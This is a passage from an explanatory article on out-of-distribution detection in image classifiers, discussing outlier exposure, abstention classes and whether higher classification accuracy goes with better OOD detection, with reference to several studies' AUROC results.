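The choice of outliers may have made the accuracy loss worse. The outliers in TIN-597 are shrunken ImageNet photographs, as are STL-10 and part of CINIC-10, so the network may have treated familiar objects as outliers because of how these photographs look. This can't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images all come from CIFAR-10.

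Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to decide whether a classifier should handle images that look different or flag them. For many uses, such as reading scans from a new hospital, handling them is better. But raw accuracy doesn't show how much a system with a threshold would lose. OE's confidence in the blurred cat is only 15%, so the system would probably reject the image whichever class came first. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be on images the system wouldn't have labelled anyway, in which case the user gets fewer answers but not necessarily more wrong ones.

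It is unclear whether an abstention class causes the same loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues' experiment with keyboards and porcupines used an abstention class, but it measured detection, not accuracy on altered images. A fair test would need to report both raw accuracy and accuracy with rejections counted as errors. The abstention network in the example rejects the blurred cat, but cat is its highest-scoring known class, so the image counts as correct in raw accuracy and as an error when rejections are included.

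### Does a more accurate classifier detect unfamiliar images better?

Many researchers have assumed that more accurate classifiers are also better at detection, even though improving detection can reduce accuracy. Sagar Vaze and colleagues reported in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022) that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at recognising unknown ones. Other studies found similar correlations. A developer who accepted this as a general rule could train the most accurate classifier available and expect better detection without working on it separately.

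Part of such a correlation follows from how researchers calculate AUROC. If a classifier's raw accuracy is a, then:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correctly labelled ID images vs OOD) + (1 − a) · AUROC(mislabelled ID images vs OOD)

Suppose the AUROC against OOD images is 90% for correctly classified ID images and 60% for misclassified ones, which tend to have low confidence, as OOD images do. The overall AUROC is then 78% if raw accuracy is 60%, and 84% if raw accuracy is 80%. The more accurate classifier is no better at separating OOD images from either group of ID images, but it misclassifies fewer ID images, and those are the ones that are hard to separate.

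Many of the earlier studies also compared networks of different designs and sizes. A larger network may be both more accurate and better at detection because it learns richer features. In that case, raising a given network's accuracy wouldn't necessarily improve its detection.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, removed this difference by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in their training methods. The methods included training on altered and blended images, longer and more elaborate training schedules, contrastive learning (which teaches a network to give similar features to different views of one image), and adversarial training (which uses images altered to cause mistakes). Krumpl et al. tested each network with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight groups of OOD images, from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits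 and artificial images.

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard ResNet-50. It was −0.08 among more accurate networks and 0.04 across all 56.

Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but the fall is very weak. A correlation of −0.08 means that the accuracy ranking accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the detection ranking. They report p-values far below 0.001 for all three correlations, but a correlation of 0.04 among 56 networks would be far from significant. The calculation presumably counted each combination of network, detector and test set as a separate observation. Many of those results come from the same network and so aren't independent, which makes the p-values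 overstate the evidence. It is safer to conclude that accuracy beyond the standard level is almost unrelated to detection.

Most of the networks below the standard accuracy had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. Their poor detection may be due to the narrower gaps rather than the lower accuracy.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared 54 networks of many designs, using MSP as the score. Among weak and middling networks, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, the results became much more scattered once accuracy reached about 75%. Vaze and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with these results if it describes a broad range of classifiers, including weak ones, but it doesn't help much when choosing between two good ones.

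Higher accuracy also doesn't always come with better OOD detection when networks are trained with different losses. In the five-run comparison by Genç and colleagues, triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away, reached 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, eight points below cross-entropy. Its near-OOD AUROC was also four points lower, but its far-OOD AUROC was the same, at 80.5%. Prototype loss, which trains each image to lie close to a central point for its class, gave accuracy one point higher than cross-entropy but near-OOD AUROC one point lower. These differences may partly reflect the detection score paired with each loss.

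The way a network gains accuracy seems to affect OOD detection more than the size of the gain does. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including training on blended images, squeezed the features into a smaller space and made the highest logits of different images more alike, which increased the overlap between ID and OOD images. But Zhang and colleagues found that some other ways of altering training images helped detection.

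The effect also depends on the detector. As accuracy rose above the standard level, AUROC fell markedly for ReAct and SCALE, which adjust the network's activations, but hardly at all for GEN, which uses the softmax probabilities. A developer who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one therefore needs to retest the detector, even if the network's design and the known classes stay the same.
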